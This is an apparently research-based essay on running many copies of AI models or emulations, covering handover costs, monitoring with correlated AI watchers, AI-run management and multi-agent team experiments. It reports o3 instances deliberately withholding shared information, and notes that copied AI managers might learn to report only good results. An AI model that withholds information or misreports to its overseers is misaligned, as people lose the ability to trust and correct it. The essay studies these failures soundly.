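Anchan and Sen compare this cost with the cost of passing work on, for tasks in which each step follows from the last. They measure losses as −log(1 − chance of failure), so that the losses from successive steps add up. Suppose each step adds a loss of *a* to every later step by filling the context, and each handover to a fresh agent loses *h*. Over *L* steps, one agent loses *aL*(*L* − 1)/2 from its growing context, while a chain of one-step agents loses *h*(*L* − 1). If we ignore the length of the notes themselves, the chain does better when:

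*L* > 2*h*/*a*

With their illustrative values of 0.02 for *h* and 0.002 for *a*, this means more than 20 steps. For a long task, each agent should do about √(2*h*/*a*) steps before handing over, which is four to five here.

Anchan and Sen tested the model on a bookkeeping task. It predicted, from separate measurements of the two effects, that agents doing five steps each would overtake a single agent at ten steps. The group won at 20, 50 and 100 steps, but the experiment included no shorter tasks, so it didn't show where the crossover happens. The agents also worked in sequence, each starting from the previous one's notes. Agents reading in parallel may lose more, because none of them knows what the others have found.

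A single agent with a lot to read also has to write summaries. In Anthropic's single-agent BrowseComp tests, Claude Opus 5 condensed its context whenever it reached 200,000 tokens. A single agent still has an advantage over a team when it needs to connect two facts. Its summaries only have to keep the first fact until it reads the second, whereas a team's summaries may have to include both.

For emulations, running faster might be better than making copies. An emulation with a speed factor of 25 would read the million words alone in 2 hours and 40 minutes, slightly sooner than the best team of 45 at human speed. If running costs are proportional to speed, as Hanson assumes, both would need about the same amount of computing. The fast emulation would not need to write reports, but it would have to remember what it had read over 67 subjective hours.

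### Fifteen hundred papers in one run

Kosmos, a research system from the company Edison Scientific, reads scientific papers on a scale no person could match. A scientist gives it a dataset and an objective, and it works for up to 12 hours (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025, *Kosmos*). In each cycle it runs up to ten tasks to search the literature and analyse the data. It adds summaries of the results to a shared record, which it uses to choose the next tasks.

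An average Kosmos run reads 1,500 papers in full, divided among 36 literature tasks, or about 42 papers each. If the papers were split evenly with no repeats, fewer than 3% of all possible pairs would go to the same task. At 15 minutes per paper, a scientist would need 375 hours to read them all. Mitchener and colleagues add two hours for each of the 166 data analyses and conclude that a run does about four months of expert work. Research groups that worked with Kosmos estimated about six months. They also estimated that running 20 cycles instead of five only about doubled the equivalent human time, so later cycles seem to have added less than earlier ones.

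The researchers asked scientists to test 102 statements from three reports without seeing Kosmos's code or citations for them. The scientists repeated analyses or looked for support in the literature, and they confirmed 79.4% of the statements.

| Kind of statement | Share that held up | Counts that fit the percentage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data analysis | 85.5% | 47 of 55 |
| Literature review | 82.1% | 23 of 28 |
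| Synthesis | 57.9% | 11 of 19 |

Synthesis statements, which interpret the results and literature together, were much less reliable than the others. Mitchener and colleagues suggest this is because Kosmos tends to mistake statistically significant results for scientifically valuable ones, though missing important details in the summaries could have the same effect. Synthesis is also harder for anyone to get right. The sample was small, so the true share of accurate synthesis statements could be from about 36% to 77%.

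Combining findings can still work well. In one run on data from mouse brains, Kosmos found that a gene called *Atp10a* was more active in a group of neurons especially vulnerable in ageing. A literature search linked the gene to the survival of neurons, and further analysis showed that the activity of *Atp10a* and nine related genes fell with age. These genes help keep a molecule on the inside of a cell's membrane. When it appears on the outside, immune cells may treat it as a signal to eat the cell. Kosmos proposed that this explains the neurons' vulnerability, and the researchers found the same pattern of gene activity in an independent dataset. That supports the explanation but doesn't prove that immune cells remove the neurons.

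An average Kosmos run produces three or four accounts of discoveries, each with about 25 claims. At the measured accuracy of 79.4%, 15 to 20 of a run's claims would be wrong, and Mitchener and colleagues know of no reliable automatic way to find them. A conclusion that needs three claims to be true has only about a 50% chance of being sound, if errors in the claims are independent. Kosmos can do months of reading in half a day, but a scientist then has many claims to verify. Each can be traced to a paper or a piece of code, though checking them takes time and expertise.

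### Facts that no search can reach

Adding instances doesn't help if none of them can access the answer. Anthropic gives the example of an agent searching the web for information that exists only in Slack, a workplace messaging service. A company can give the agent access to its Slack messages. Zhang and colleagues name paywalls as one limit on what Argus can find, and a subscription can get an agent past them.

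Other facts are not in any digital record. A laboratory may have abandoned an experiment because a technician noticed that a machine overheated in the afternoons, and nobody wrote this down. A thousand instances could read everything the laboratory published without learning why the experiment ended. One of them would have to ask the technician, who would answer at the speed of human speech. If nobody remembered the reason, someone would have to watch the machine to find it.

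The system also has to recognise when to stop looking. Some of Anthropic's early agents went on searching the web for sources that didn't exist. This can waste many tokens even if it happens rarely. Suppose a team uses 100,000 tokens on a question it can answer, but reaches its limit of a million on one it can't. If one question in ten has no answer in any record the team can reach, those questions take up more than half of its tokens.

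## A watcher at every post: copies used for monitoring

The technician noticed that the laboratory's machine overheated in the afternoons only by happening to look at the right time. People monitor patients, instruments and organisations to avoid relying on such luck, but human watchers have well-known weaknesses.

During the Second World War, British airmen searching for German submarines by radar missed more of them the longer they had been watching. The psychologist Norman Mackworth began studying the problem in 1943. He asked people to watch a clock hand that moved in regular steps and report its occasional double jumps. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes a steep fall in accuracy over the first half hour of a two-hour watch, followed by a slower decline. The first drop was about 10%, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*,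 a National Academies chapter.

Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement. Mackworth found that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove it, but urging people to pay attention had no effect. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) discusses three possible causes. Watchers may become worse at telling signals from everything else, become more reluctant to report doubtful ones, or stop looking. If reluctance is the main cause, fresh watchers would catch signals that tired ones miss, but they would also raise more false alarms.

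People also have limited attention. In one experiment, observers who monitored three displays at once got worse from the first signal. *Attitudes Towards Remote Monitoring for Falls Prevention* reports that technicians who watch hospital patients by video each follow 6 to 15 at a time. At that rate, a million patients would need 67,000 to 167,000 technicians on duty at any moment.

With enough hardware, a hospital could give every patient a digital watcher. Emulations would presumably inherit the vigilance decrement, the human tendency to miss more signals as a watch goes on, but the hospital could replace each one with a rested copy every 15 minutes. It could also train the original on frequent signals before copying it. People who practise this way do better later even when signals are rare, and every copy would keep the benefit.

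AI models don't get bored, though they can lose track of instructions as their context fills up. A hospital can start a new instance for each reading, but that instance needs a record of the patient's earlier condition. *A Proactive Longitudinal Clinical Agent for ICU Monitoring* (2026) describes ICUGuardian, an AI system that keeps such a record and groups repeated alerts about the same problem. In tests on intensive-care data, it detected 97.6% of events in which a single measurement deteriorated and issued 1.2 alerts per detected event. A comparison method detected 78.2% and issued 7.3 alerts per detected event.

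### A hundred thousand false alarms a day

Suppose a network has a million feeds with a copy watching each, and one real emergency happens somewhere on the network each day. The copies never miss an emergency, and each raises a false alarm only once every ten days. Together they raise one true alarm and 100,000 false ones a day. At one minute per alarm, checking them all would take more than 200 people working eight-hour shifts.

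Half the alarms would be real only if each copy raised a false alarm no more than once in a million days, or about 2,700 years. This is the base-rate problem. When an event is rare, false alarms outnumber true ones even if each watcher is very reliable. Each added feed also brings more false alarms for the same people to answer.

Hospitals already have this problem on a smaller scale. *Veritas-RPM* (2026) cites a study of patients with implanted devices in which 59.7% of the alerts were false. False alarms may slow the response to real ones. When Segall, Joines and Baldwin (2022) simulated abnormal heart rhythms in a hospital, nurses responded more slowly as their perceived workload rose.

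Some alarms give almost no indication of who is in danger. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) followed an AI alarm system in an intensive care unit in Bern. In the hour after admission, patients who later developed circulatory or respiratory failure set off 0.164 alarms per patient-hour, compared with 0.174 for patients who remained stable.

### A sepsis alarm in two emergency departments

Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues (*Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*, 2025) tested an AI system in two San Diego emergency departments in May and June 2024. The system monitored 754 patient visits for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection that was present in 139 of them.

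Every hour, an older program scores each patient's risk of sepsis from vital signs, laboratory results and other records. A score above 0.75 triggers an alert. If the score is between 0.5 and 0.75, a language model reads the clinical notes and looks for signs of sepsis and of conditions that resemble it. The system then ranks the possible diagnoses and sends an alert only if severe sepsis is among the top five and the notes suggest a bacterial infection.

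| Measure | Older program alone | With the language model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sepsis cases detected | 70.8% | 70.8% |
| Alerts that were right | 25.1% | 58.2% |
| False alarms per patient-hour | 0.034 | 0.0086 |
| Average time between false alarms for one patient | 29 hours | 4.8 days |

Adding the language model removed three quarters of the false alarms without reducing the share of cases detected. Some of the remaining false alarms were still useful, since two clinicians reviewed 50 of them and agreed that 31 of the patients had a suspected bacterial infection. But the system still missed 29% of sepsis cases, and the study measured only the accuracy of the alerts, not whether patients recovered better.

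These results also depend on how common sepsis was. About 18% of the visits involved it, far more than in most places where a hospital might put a watcher. If we treat the percentages as counts of patients, about 11.5% of those without sepsis set off a false alarm. On a ward where only 1% of patients had sepsis, about 6% of the same system's alerts would be correct. With a million patients, its false-alarm rate would produce about 206,000 false alarms a day, twice as many as in the imagined network.

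### Several copies on one feed

A hospital could try to filter out false alarms by having several copies watch each patient. This would work well if the copies made mistakes independently, but a loose sensor that looks like a failing heart to one copy will probably look that way to the others.

We can calculate how much this matters. Suppose *n* watchers each estimate a patient's risk, their errors have variance *v*, and the correlation between any two watchers' errors is *r*. The variance of their average is *v*(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. With *m* independent watchers it would be *v*/*m*. The two are equal when:

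*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

So *n* correlated watchers are worth *m* independent ones. However many there are, they can't be worth more than 1/*r*.

| Watchers | Worth at *r* = 0.1 | Worth at *r* = 0.3 | Worth at *r* = 0.6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| Ceiling | 10 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

Instead of averaging, the hospital might raise an alarm only if two watchers agree. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two watchers make the same mistake. If each is wrong with probability *p*, it becomes:

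chance that both are wrong = *p*² + *rp*(1 − *p*)

In the network with a million feeds, each copy has about a 10% chance of a false alarm on any day. Requiring two watchers on each feed to agree would cut the daily false alarms from 100,000 to 10,000 if their errors were independent, but only to 37,000 if their errors had a correlation of 0.3. The network would also miss more emergencies, although correlation reduces this loss. If each watcher catches 90% of emergencies, both catch 81% when their errors are independent and about 84% when the correlation is 0.3.

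### How often AI models make the same mistakes

Copies of one model can give almost identical answers to the same prompt. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) gave models the same prompts ten times, with little randomness in the output. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash scored at least 0.97. GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.60 on one set of questions and 0.77 on another. These scores measure agreement rather than error, but copies that nearly always agree will also share most of their mistakes.

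Different models are less alike than copies, but their errors are still far from independent. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. An answer counted as correct if it matched the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to only 2.18 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Kohli estimates that panels of ten people were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent judges across three sets of questions.

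The problem may not disappear as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more correlated errors. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, chose the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models failed a question, they picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

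Changing the instructions doesn't seem to make watchers much more independent. Kohli's nine models were worth 2.15 to 2.18 independent ones with reworded prompts or reordered answer choices. But every model got the same new prompt, so the test doesn't show what happens when each watcher gets different instructions. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) tested models with five versions of an instruction to judge a person's behaviour or opinion, and four of the five usually produced the same judgement.

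*Model Capability Dominates* (Nitarach, 2026) tested a bigger change by having one model attempt each of 50 competition mathematics problems eight times, with a mixture of strategies across the attempts, such as working backwards or starting with small cases. The mixtures scored 38 to 40, compared with an average of 39.3 when all eight attempts had the same instructions. Nitarach argues that the attempts were already independent because their correlation on each problem was slightly negative. But the formula used always gives −1/(*N* − 1) for *N* attempts, whatever the votes, so it can't show independence. It also leaves out problems that every attempt got wrong, where shared mistakes do the most harm. A simpler explanation for the similar scores is that the alternative strategies were mostly weaker, which cancelled any benefit from variety.

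Using models from different companies helps a little. Gorbett and colleagues compared pairs of models, using each model's internal activity to read whether it judged claims true or false. With one method, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation of their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. Yet the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another method it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Two inaccurate watchers often make the same mistake by chance, so a hospital may gain more by choosing accurate watchers than different ones.

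Some shared mistakes can be found without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues pair each claim with its opposite, for example that 72 is more than 61 and that 72 is less than 61. If two models both accept both claims, they must share an error. A hospital could likewise ask its watchers, in separate questions, whether a patient is getting worse and whether the patient is not getting worse. This wouldn't reveal a mistake if the watchers' answers to the two questions were consistent with each other.

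Giving a second watcher different evidence is probably more useful than making it a different model. In San Diego, the language model removed so many false alarms because it read notes that the older program didn't use. If a second watcher checks a patient's blood pressure, a loose heart sensor won't mislead it.

Copies watching a million feeds can also all miss the same problem. Suppose a new kind of infusion pump fails in an unfamiliar way at 100 hospitals, and only one watcher in twenty would recognise the problem. If each hospital has a different, independently chosen watcher, the chance that at least one notices is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. If all 100 are copies of one watcher, there is a 95% chance that none of them notices.

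### When a faster watcher helps

A faster watcher still has to wait for the next reading. If readings arrive at regular intervals, the average time between the start of a problem and the response is:

delay = interval/2 + thinking time/*k* + response time

Suppose readings come every hour, the watcher needs ten minutes to judge each one, and a nurse takes 15 minutes to arrive. The average delay between the start of a problem and the nurse's arrival is then 55 minutes. Making the watcher 100 times faster (*k* = 100) reduces this to about 45 minutes, while taking a reading every ten minutes reduces it to 30 at the watcher's original speed.

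The sepsis system had hourly data too. Half of the patients with sepsis developed it within 2.3 hours of their first assessment, so the system had only two or three readings from them before the sepsis began. More frequent measurements might have allowed earlier warnings, but a faster language model could have saved at most the time spent reading the notes.

A faster watcher can think longer about each reading. With a speed factor of 100, it has 100 subjective hours before the next hourly reading. It could use them to compare the patient with thousands of earlier cases or work through several explanations for an odd result. Or it could spend ten subjective minutes on each patient and watch 600 patients, instead of the six it could watch at normal speed. This would need fewer copies, though perhaps no less computing.

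More thought doesn't always improve a judgement. When Kohli asked the nine models to reason step by step, the panel's accuracy fell from 72.0% to 69.2%, and the correlation between the models' errors rose from 0.39 to 0.46. More thought also can't recover a symptom that the sensors didn't record.

Running an emulation at high speed would also make its watch much longer in subjective time. At 1,000 times human speed, it would reach the end of Mackworth's first half hour in 1.8 seconds, then wait almost six subjective weeks for the next hourly reading. The hospital would do better to pause it between readings, so that it experienced them one after another. AI models already work this way, because an instance does nothing until a program sends it an input.

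### Police spurs that report only violations

Monitoring people's records raises a different problem, because the watcher also learns private information unrelated to the investigation. A human investigator can promise not to repeat it but can't choose to forget it. Hanson suggests that ems could use spurs for this work. A police spur would study somebody's private information, report only legal violations, and then end or retire. Auditors could examine a company's accounts in the same way.

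Hanson also describes a "safe", a closed system that holds two spurs and returns only one bit of information. Suppose an officer says that secret evidence justifies a search, and a citizen doubts it. Each sends a spur into the safe, where the officer's spur shows the evidence to the citizen's. The safe then returns only whether the citizen's spur agrees. The citizen can trust this answer more than the officer's word, because it comes from a spur with the citizen's own judgement.

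An AI instance could do similar work today if its operator deleted everything except its verdict. In either case, somebody has to make sure that the watcher reports nothing else and that no record survives. Many short reports can together reveal a lot, since twenty well-chosen yes-or-no answers are enough to pick out one person among a million.

The base-rate problem is especially awkward here because someone must look at a household's private records to check an accusation, even if the household is innocent. Suppose one household in a thousand has committed a reportable violation, and a spur catches every violation but wrongly accuses 1% of innocent households. For every 1,000 households searched, it reports the guilty one and about ten innocent ones.

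### A manager who follows every team

The chief executive of a large company has too many employees to watch them all. If Google's Sundar Pichai divided a 2,000-hour working year equally among 200,000 employees, each would get 36 seconds. He must instead rely on what Dwarkesh Patel, in the 2025 essay *What fully automated firms will look like*, calls "filtered reports and dashboards".

Patel imagines a future AI with the abilities of a top executive, which he calls AI Sundar. Copies of it would replace all of Google's 30,000 middle managers and review every proposed change to the company's code. A central "mega-Sundar" would learn from everything the copies saw. Patel is writing about AI systems that are as capable as people, not about emulations, and he says he is only 25% sure that such firms would work roughly this way.

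With 30,000 copies for 200,000 employees, each copy would follow about seven people and could spend 300 hours a year on each of them, even if it worked only human hours at human speed. It could read the code itself instead of a report on it, and notice a failing project months before the project missed a deadline. This seems an advantage over human management.

Bringing all this together in one mind is harder. If each copy sent a 500-word report every week, mega-Sundar would receive 15 million words, and the reports would leave out details that mattered only in combination. Patel expects the copies to share more than reports, by exchanging their internal representations or editing mega-Sundar's weights directly. Averaging weight changes would be a poor way to pass on a warning that only one copy had noticed, so passing on such warnings depends largely on whether the other methods work. Mega-Sundar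 would also have to sort through false alarms, about a thousand a day if each copy raised one mistaken concern a month.

Patel thinks that copies would not pursue their own interests at the company's expense, whereas human managers sometimes do. That would make copies better watchers, because human managers often have reasons to hide bad news. But training could give copies such reasons too. Cursor's coding model learned to avoid risky edits when its rewards favored this, and a copied manager rewarded for its team's results might learn to report only good ones.

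Even honest copies would share the original's misjudgements. Suppose AI Sundar wrongly believes that customers want a product to have more features. If 30,000 copies then read complaints that the product has become too complicated, each may still conclude that it needs more features. Among 30,000 human managers, a few would probably disagree, though the company might not listen to them.

Patel relies on the market to correct such mistakes, because a firm that misreads its customers eventually loses money. This check doesn't depend on what the copies believe, but it may come years after the first complaints. The owners might not be able to step in sooner. Patel expects them to know no more about the firm than shareholders do now, while its managers know almost everything. Shareholders could appoint an AI auditor to read the same records, but another copy of AI Sundar would probably approve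 of the extra features too.

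## Teams of identical agents on one task

When copies write one program together, they need to communicate because each has to fit its work to what the others are doing, while a thousand copies that each watch one patient hardly need to. Since 2025, researchers have run controlled experiments on teams of AI agents that must combine their work. Most of these teams consisted of instances of a single model, so the experiments are a fairly direct test of how well copies work together.

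### Four kinds of team

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In an independent team, the agents have no contact, and a program simply joins their outputs. In a centralised team, a lead agent assigns the work and checks the results. In a decentralised team, the agents debate until they agree. A hybrid team has a leader, but its members can also message each other directly.

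The researchers ran nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six tests, though one model was no longer available for two of them. This gave 260 combinations of model, design and test, so each team apparently ran on a single model. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers gave the single agent extra rounds of reasoning to match the team's total.

| Test | Single agent's score | Relative change, independent team | Relative change, centralised team |
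| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +81% |
| Web browsing | 31.8% | −35% | 0% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1% |
| Software repairs | 52.2% | −15% | −3% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% | −50% |

Decentralised teams did best at web browsing (+9%) and office tasks (+6%). Averaged over all tests and designs, teams did 0.3% worse than one agent.

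Financial analysis divides easily among agents. One can read the news about a merger while another goes through the company's filings and a third looks at its operations. The Minecraft tasks are short sequences of steps. To make a diorite wall, a single agent needs three turns to look up the recipe, move six blocks into a grid and craft the wall. The centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe, a second to check an inventory that everyone could already see, and a third to do the crafting. The agents then used much of their budget on messages to each other.

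Kim and colleagues also scored the tests for complexity. Financial analysis and Minecraft planning scored almost the same, at 0.41 and 0.42. Whether a team helps therefore seems to depend less on how complex a task is than on whether agents can work on its parts separately.

The paper's statistical model explains about 37% of the variation in performance among combinations it wasn't fitted to, or 41% with a different measure of the AI models' ability. It also picks the best design for 87% of such combinations. But a much simpler model that uses only ability, the number of tools and the number of agents explains 36%, so the detailed measurements of coordination add very little.

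In *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, the published version of the study, Kim and colleagues conclude that a single agent's score is the most reliable guide to whether a team will help. Adding agents rarely helps once that score passes a threshold, which the earlier version puts at about 45%. This rule correctly predicted the effect of teamwork in 94% of the combinations on software repairs and command-line tasks. It would also fit the small gains that Anthropic's strongest models get from teams on BrowseComp. But six tests are too few to separate the effect of the single agent's score from that of the task's divisibility, because single agents happened to do well on the most sequential test and badly on the most divisible one.

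Mistakes also spread through a team. If one agent misreads a figure and another builds on it, both have to redo their work, or the mistake ends up in the final answer. Kim and colleagues estimate that this kind of failure multiplied wasted work by 17.2 in independent teams and by 4.4 in centralised ones, where the leader could catch errors. But the teams' failure rate was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times the single agent's.

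### Data divided among a hundred agents

In the financial tests, any agent could in principle have looked up everything. *SILO-BENCH* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) made cooperation necessary by giving each agent only part of the data. Teams of 2 to 100 agents, all running on the same model, worked on 30 kinds of problem. The easiest problems need only a summary from each agent, such as the largest number in its data. In the middle group, which includes computing a running total, agents need results from their neighbours. The hardest, such as sorting a list scattered across the team, may require information from everyone.

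For comparison, a single agent received all the data at once. The table shows how far the teams' success rate fell below the single agent's, as a share of the single agent's rate, when both used the model GPT-OSS-120B.

| Agents | Summaries | Results from neighbours | Information from everyone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 15% | 31% | 49% |
| 10 | 33% | 70% | 85% |
| 50 | 46% | 80% | 100% |
| 100 | 50% | 62% | 100% |

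The amount of data grew with the size of the team, so the single agent struggled too. Given as much data as 50 agents would share, it solved only 27% of the hardest problems, while the team of 50 solved none. The scoring was also strict, because every agent had to submit the complete answer, while a real team would usually need only one member to have it.

The agents were fairly good at deciding whom to contact. When looking for the largest number, they spontaneously sent their results to one agent, the best arrangement for that task. They were worse at knowing when they had heard enough. In about 37% of the runs that Liu and colleagues examined, agents answered too early. One did so after hearing from only 28 of 100 agents. In about 30%, the agents couldn't agree. One team of 100 produced 12 different values for the same checksum, although 86 members agreed on one. In 29%, agents received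 all the data and still got the sum wrong. Some runs failed in more than one of these ways.

Part of the difficulty is that the number of possible conversations grows much faster than the team. With *n* agents there are:

*n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs

Two agents form one pair, ten form 45, and 100 form 4,950. In Liu and colleagues' experiments with another model, DeepSeek-V3.1, each agent sent about three messages on average in a team of two and about 14 in a team of 100, where it had 99 teammates.

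A leader reduces the number of channels to *n* − 1, but has to take in everything the others send. Having a leader worked for finding the largest number. On the hardest problems, teams in which a leader emerged did worse, because the data overwhelmed the leader.

In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) had between one and 32 agents build web applications such as a shop or a library catalogue. All the agents used the same Kimi model but had different roles, such as product manager or engineer. For most applications, the number of tokens per agent was lowest with about eight agents, but this doesn't make eight the best team size. An agent can use fewer tokens simply because it has less to do, and the total kept rising as the team grew, so a single agent used the fewest tokens overall. The experiment also didn't compare the quality of the applications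 across team sizes.

*MECoBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often teams of one to five agents, apparently all running the same model within a team, succeeded at household tasks in a simulated apartment. Each team had 60 steps in total, so two agents got 30 each and five got 12. Most models did better with two agents than with one, even though the total number of steps was the same, and two agents also need only half as many rounds. In larger teams the success rate levelled off and then fell. When teams had a leader, a model with 32 billion weights gained from a third agent, while one with 8 billion did best with two. Larger teams held up better on tasks with more objects to find and move, presumably because there was more work to divide.

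### Two changes to the same code

Programmers often change the same program for different reasons. Suppose one wants a list sorted without regard to capital letters, and another wants it in descending order. Both changes are easy to make and affect the same line. One line can do both, but if the programmers replace it separately, their versions conflict.

Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, built 155 cases of this kind from real software projects. In the cases they call contradictory, two requirements compete for the same code, but a single solution can satisfy both. In complementary cases, the two changes have to fit together, for example because one agent writes a function that the other's code will use. The researchers tested pairs of Claude Opus 4.8 instances on 85 of the cases, and pairs of instances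 of each of three other models on all 155.

The table shows how often Claude Opus 4.8 satisfied both requirements. Costs are for the contradictory cases, relative to one agent that does everything.

| Arrangement | Contradictory | Complementary | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One agent with both requirements | 62% | 86% | 1.00 |
| One agent that delegates each requirement | 58% | 77% | 1.58 |
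| Two agents, one after the other | 54% | 77% | 1.18 |
| Two at once, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% | 1.17 |
| Two at once, told that the other exists | 26% | 60% | 1.14 |
| Two at once, with messages at set checkpoints | 32% | 77% | 2.23 |
| Two at once, with messages and both requirements | 56% | 83% | 2.74 |

When agents could check their work against the reference tests, one agent with both requirements passed 98% of the contradictory cases, and two parallel agents passed 38%. The gap doesn't measure teamwork alone, because the single agent had the tests for both requirements and each parallel agent had only the tests for its own. The parallel agents also didn't know that anyone else was working on the code. Two human programmers in that position would probably also produce conflicting changes.

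The agents' information seems to have mattered more than their number. In the contradictory cases, an agent that had both requirements could delegate them to two others with little loss. Parallel agents did almost as well once each had the other's requirement, though at nearly three times the cost. In 58% of the parallel agents' failures on contradictory cases, each agent's change passed its own tests but no way of combining the changes worked. By contrast, 92% of the single agent's failures were ordinary programming mistakes.

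Messaging helped the agents less than one might expect. They usually wrote about the right things, but some didn't read their messages in time. Other pairs agreed on a good joint design but failed because each agent expected the other to merge the code. Some pairs avoided the disputed code altogether.

Working in turn recovered most of the loss at almost no extra cost, because the second agent could read what the first had written. But it gives up the time savings of parallel work, and with a hundred agents the last would have to wait for the other 99. Even when the agents took turns, the second overwrote much of the first one's work in 23% of handovers in the contradictory cases. Showing agents the history of the code raised overwriting from 15% to 30% of handovers across both kinds of case. According to Mediratta and colleagues, agents that saw the history often compared earlier edits with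 their own requirement and replaced them as failed attempts to meet it. Without the history, they were more likely to treat the same lines as part of how the program worked.

### Whether copies understand one another

Copies of a mind share its concepts, so it is plausible that they would communicate better than people do, as Sotala expected. But Sotala's argument omits that the same mind can interpret a message differently depending on what other information it has.

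*The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) paired models with identical copies of themselves. Each pair had to find a way through a small maze. Each copy received a map with about half the squares hidden, and together the two maps showed the whole maze. The copies could write whatever they liked, but they had to agree on every move. For comparison, a single instance received both incomplete maps.

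Virtually all of the 32 models did significantly worse with a copy than alone. In one exchange between two instances of Grok-3, the first gave positions as row and column, and the second read them as column and row. The start was at (1,1) and the goal at (5,5), which are the same in either order, so nothing revealed the mistake at first. The message was ambiguous even though both instances had the same concepts of row and column.

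Some models avoided this. OpenAI's o3 began by proposing a system of coordinates, stating where the start was and asking for the squares it couldn't see. GPT-4.1-mini, which could also solve such mazes alone, explained the symbols on its map but didn't propose a way to describe positions or clearly say where it was starting. Across many conversations, pairs that settled such points did better. Davidson and colleagues also found that a stronger model could help a weaker one just by writing the first few messages. Establishing a common understanding therefore seems to be a skill that some models lack, and copies of such a model share that weakness.

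The experiment shows that having the same weights isn't enough for agents to work well together. It had no human pairs, so it doesn't show that people would have done better.

Sotala also expected that copies with the same goals could cooperate perfectly if their designers gave them no self-interest. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, tested something close to this. Ten instances of one model each held some of 100 pieces of information, and each needed pieces from the others to complete its tasks. Sending a piece carried no penalty, and the sender kept its own copy. The researchers instructed every instance to maximise the whole group's revenue.

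The obvious best policy was for each agent to ask for what it needed, send what others asked for, and submit each task as soon as it was complete. A simple program that followed this policy completed about 204 tasks in 20 rounds. Teams of Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 79% of that and teams of o3-mini reached 50%, while the more capable o3 reached only 17%.

To find out why, Yadav and colleagues automated one half of the exchange at a time. When a program answered every request, teams of o3 reached 95% of the best result, so they could do the rest of the job. When a program made the requests and o3 answered them, the teams reached only 15%. Yadav and colleagues conclude that o3 withheld information, and the models' written reasoning included explicit decisions to do so. A small bonus for sharing helped models that had this problem.

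The result for o3-mini is harder to interpret. It answered 95% of requests in the ordinary runs, yet its teams' score fell from 50% to 17% when a program asked for everything automatically. A model unwilling to share should have been unwilling in both cases. Perhaps o3-mini couldn't handle so many requests, which may also explain part of o3's low score. These models are all from 2025, and newer ones may share more readily. But the experiment gives reason to doubt that copies will help one another merely because they are copies with the same instructions.

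### Sending thoughts instead of text

Sotala also suggested that digital minds could exchange thoughts directly. For instances of an AI model, this would mean transferring activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. Instances of the same model could read each other's activations without translation because they have the same weights.

This could prevent some of the failures above. If the first instance of Grok-3 had been able to send its internal representation of the maze, the second would have had much less to misread. Sending the representation would also save time, since the receiver wouldn't have to process a long report from the beginning.

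But an instance's activations depend only on its weights and on the text and images it has processed, including its own reasoning. The receiver already has the same weights, so activations can't convey anything it couldn't work out from a complete transcript. They convey much more than a short summary does. So would the transcript, but the receiver would have to read it. And an instance that takes in everything the other 99 have processed has the same problem as a single agent with too much in its context.

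Many failures would also persist with a wider channel. In the experiments by Liu, Yang and colleagues, some agents had all the data but added it up wrongly, and others stopped asking too soon. The programmers who each expected the other to merge the code had understood the plan. Agents that withhold information they could send without losing anything might also withhold their activations.

Emulations copied from one person could exchange thoughts directly only until their separate experiences had made their brains too different.

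### Following a chain of pointers

Some problems are hard to share even among copies that communicate perfectly. Suppose each page of a 2,000-page book contains only the number of another page. A reader starts at page 1, turns to the page it names, then to the page that one names, and so on. The problem is to find which page the reader is on after 1,024 steps.

Computer scientists call this pointer chasing. A single reader has to look up 1,024 pages in order. If ten readers each take 200 pages, nine of them are always waiting for the one who holds the current page. Dividing the book makes things slightly worse, because most steps also require a message to another reader.

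A single AI model can solve the problem by following the chain of pointers, looking up each one in turn. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) proves, for a simplified model of how language models process text, that one reasoning step per pointer is enough. *Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues, 2025) studies teams of idealised language models that divide an input among themselves and send each other one token at a time. It finds that, for chains of lookups, adding agents doesn't reduce the time in the worst case, while the number of messages grows in proportion to the length of the chain.

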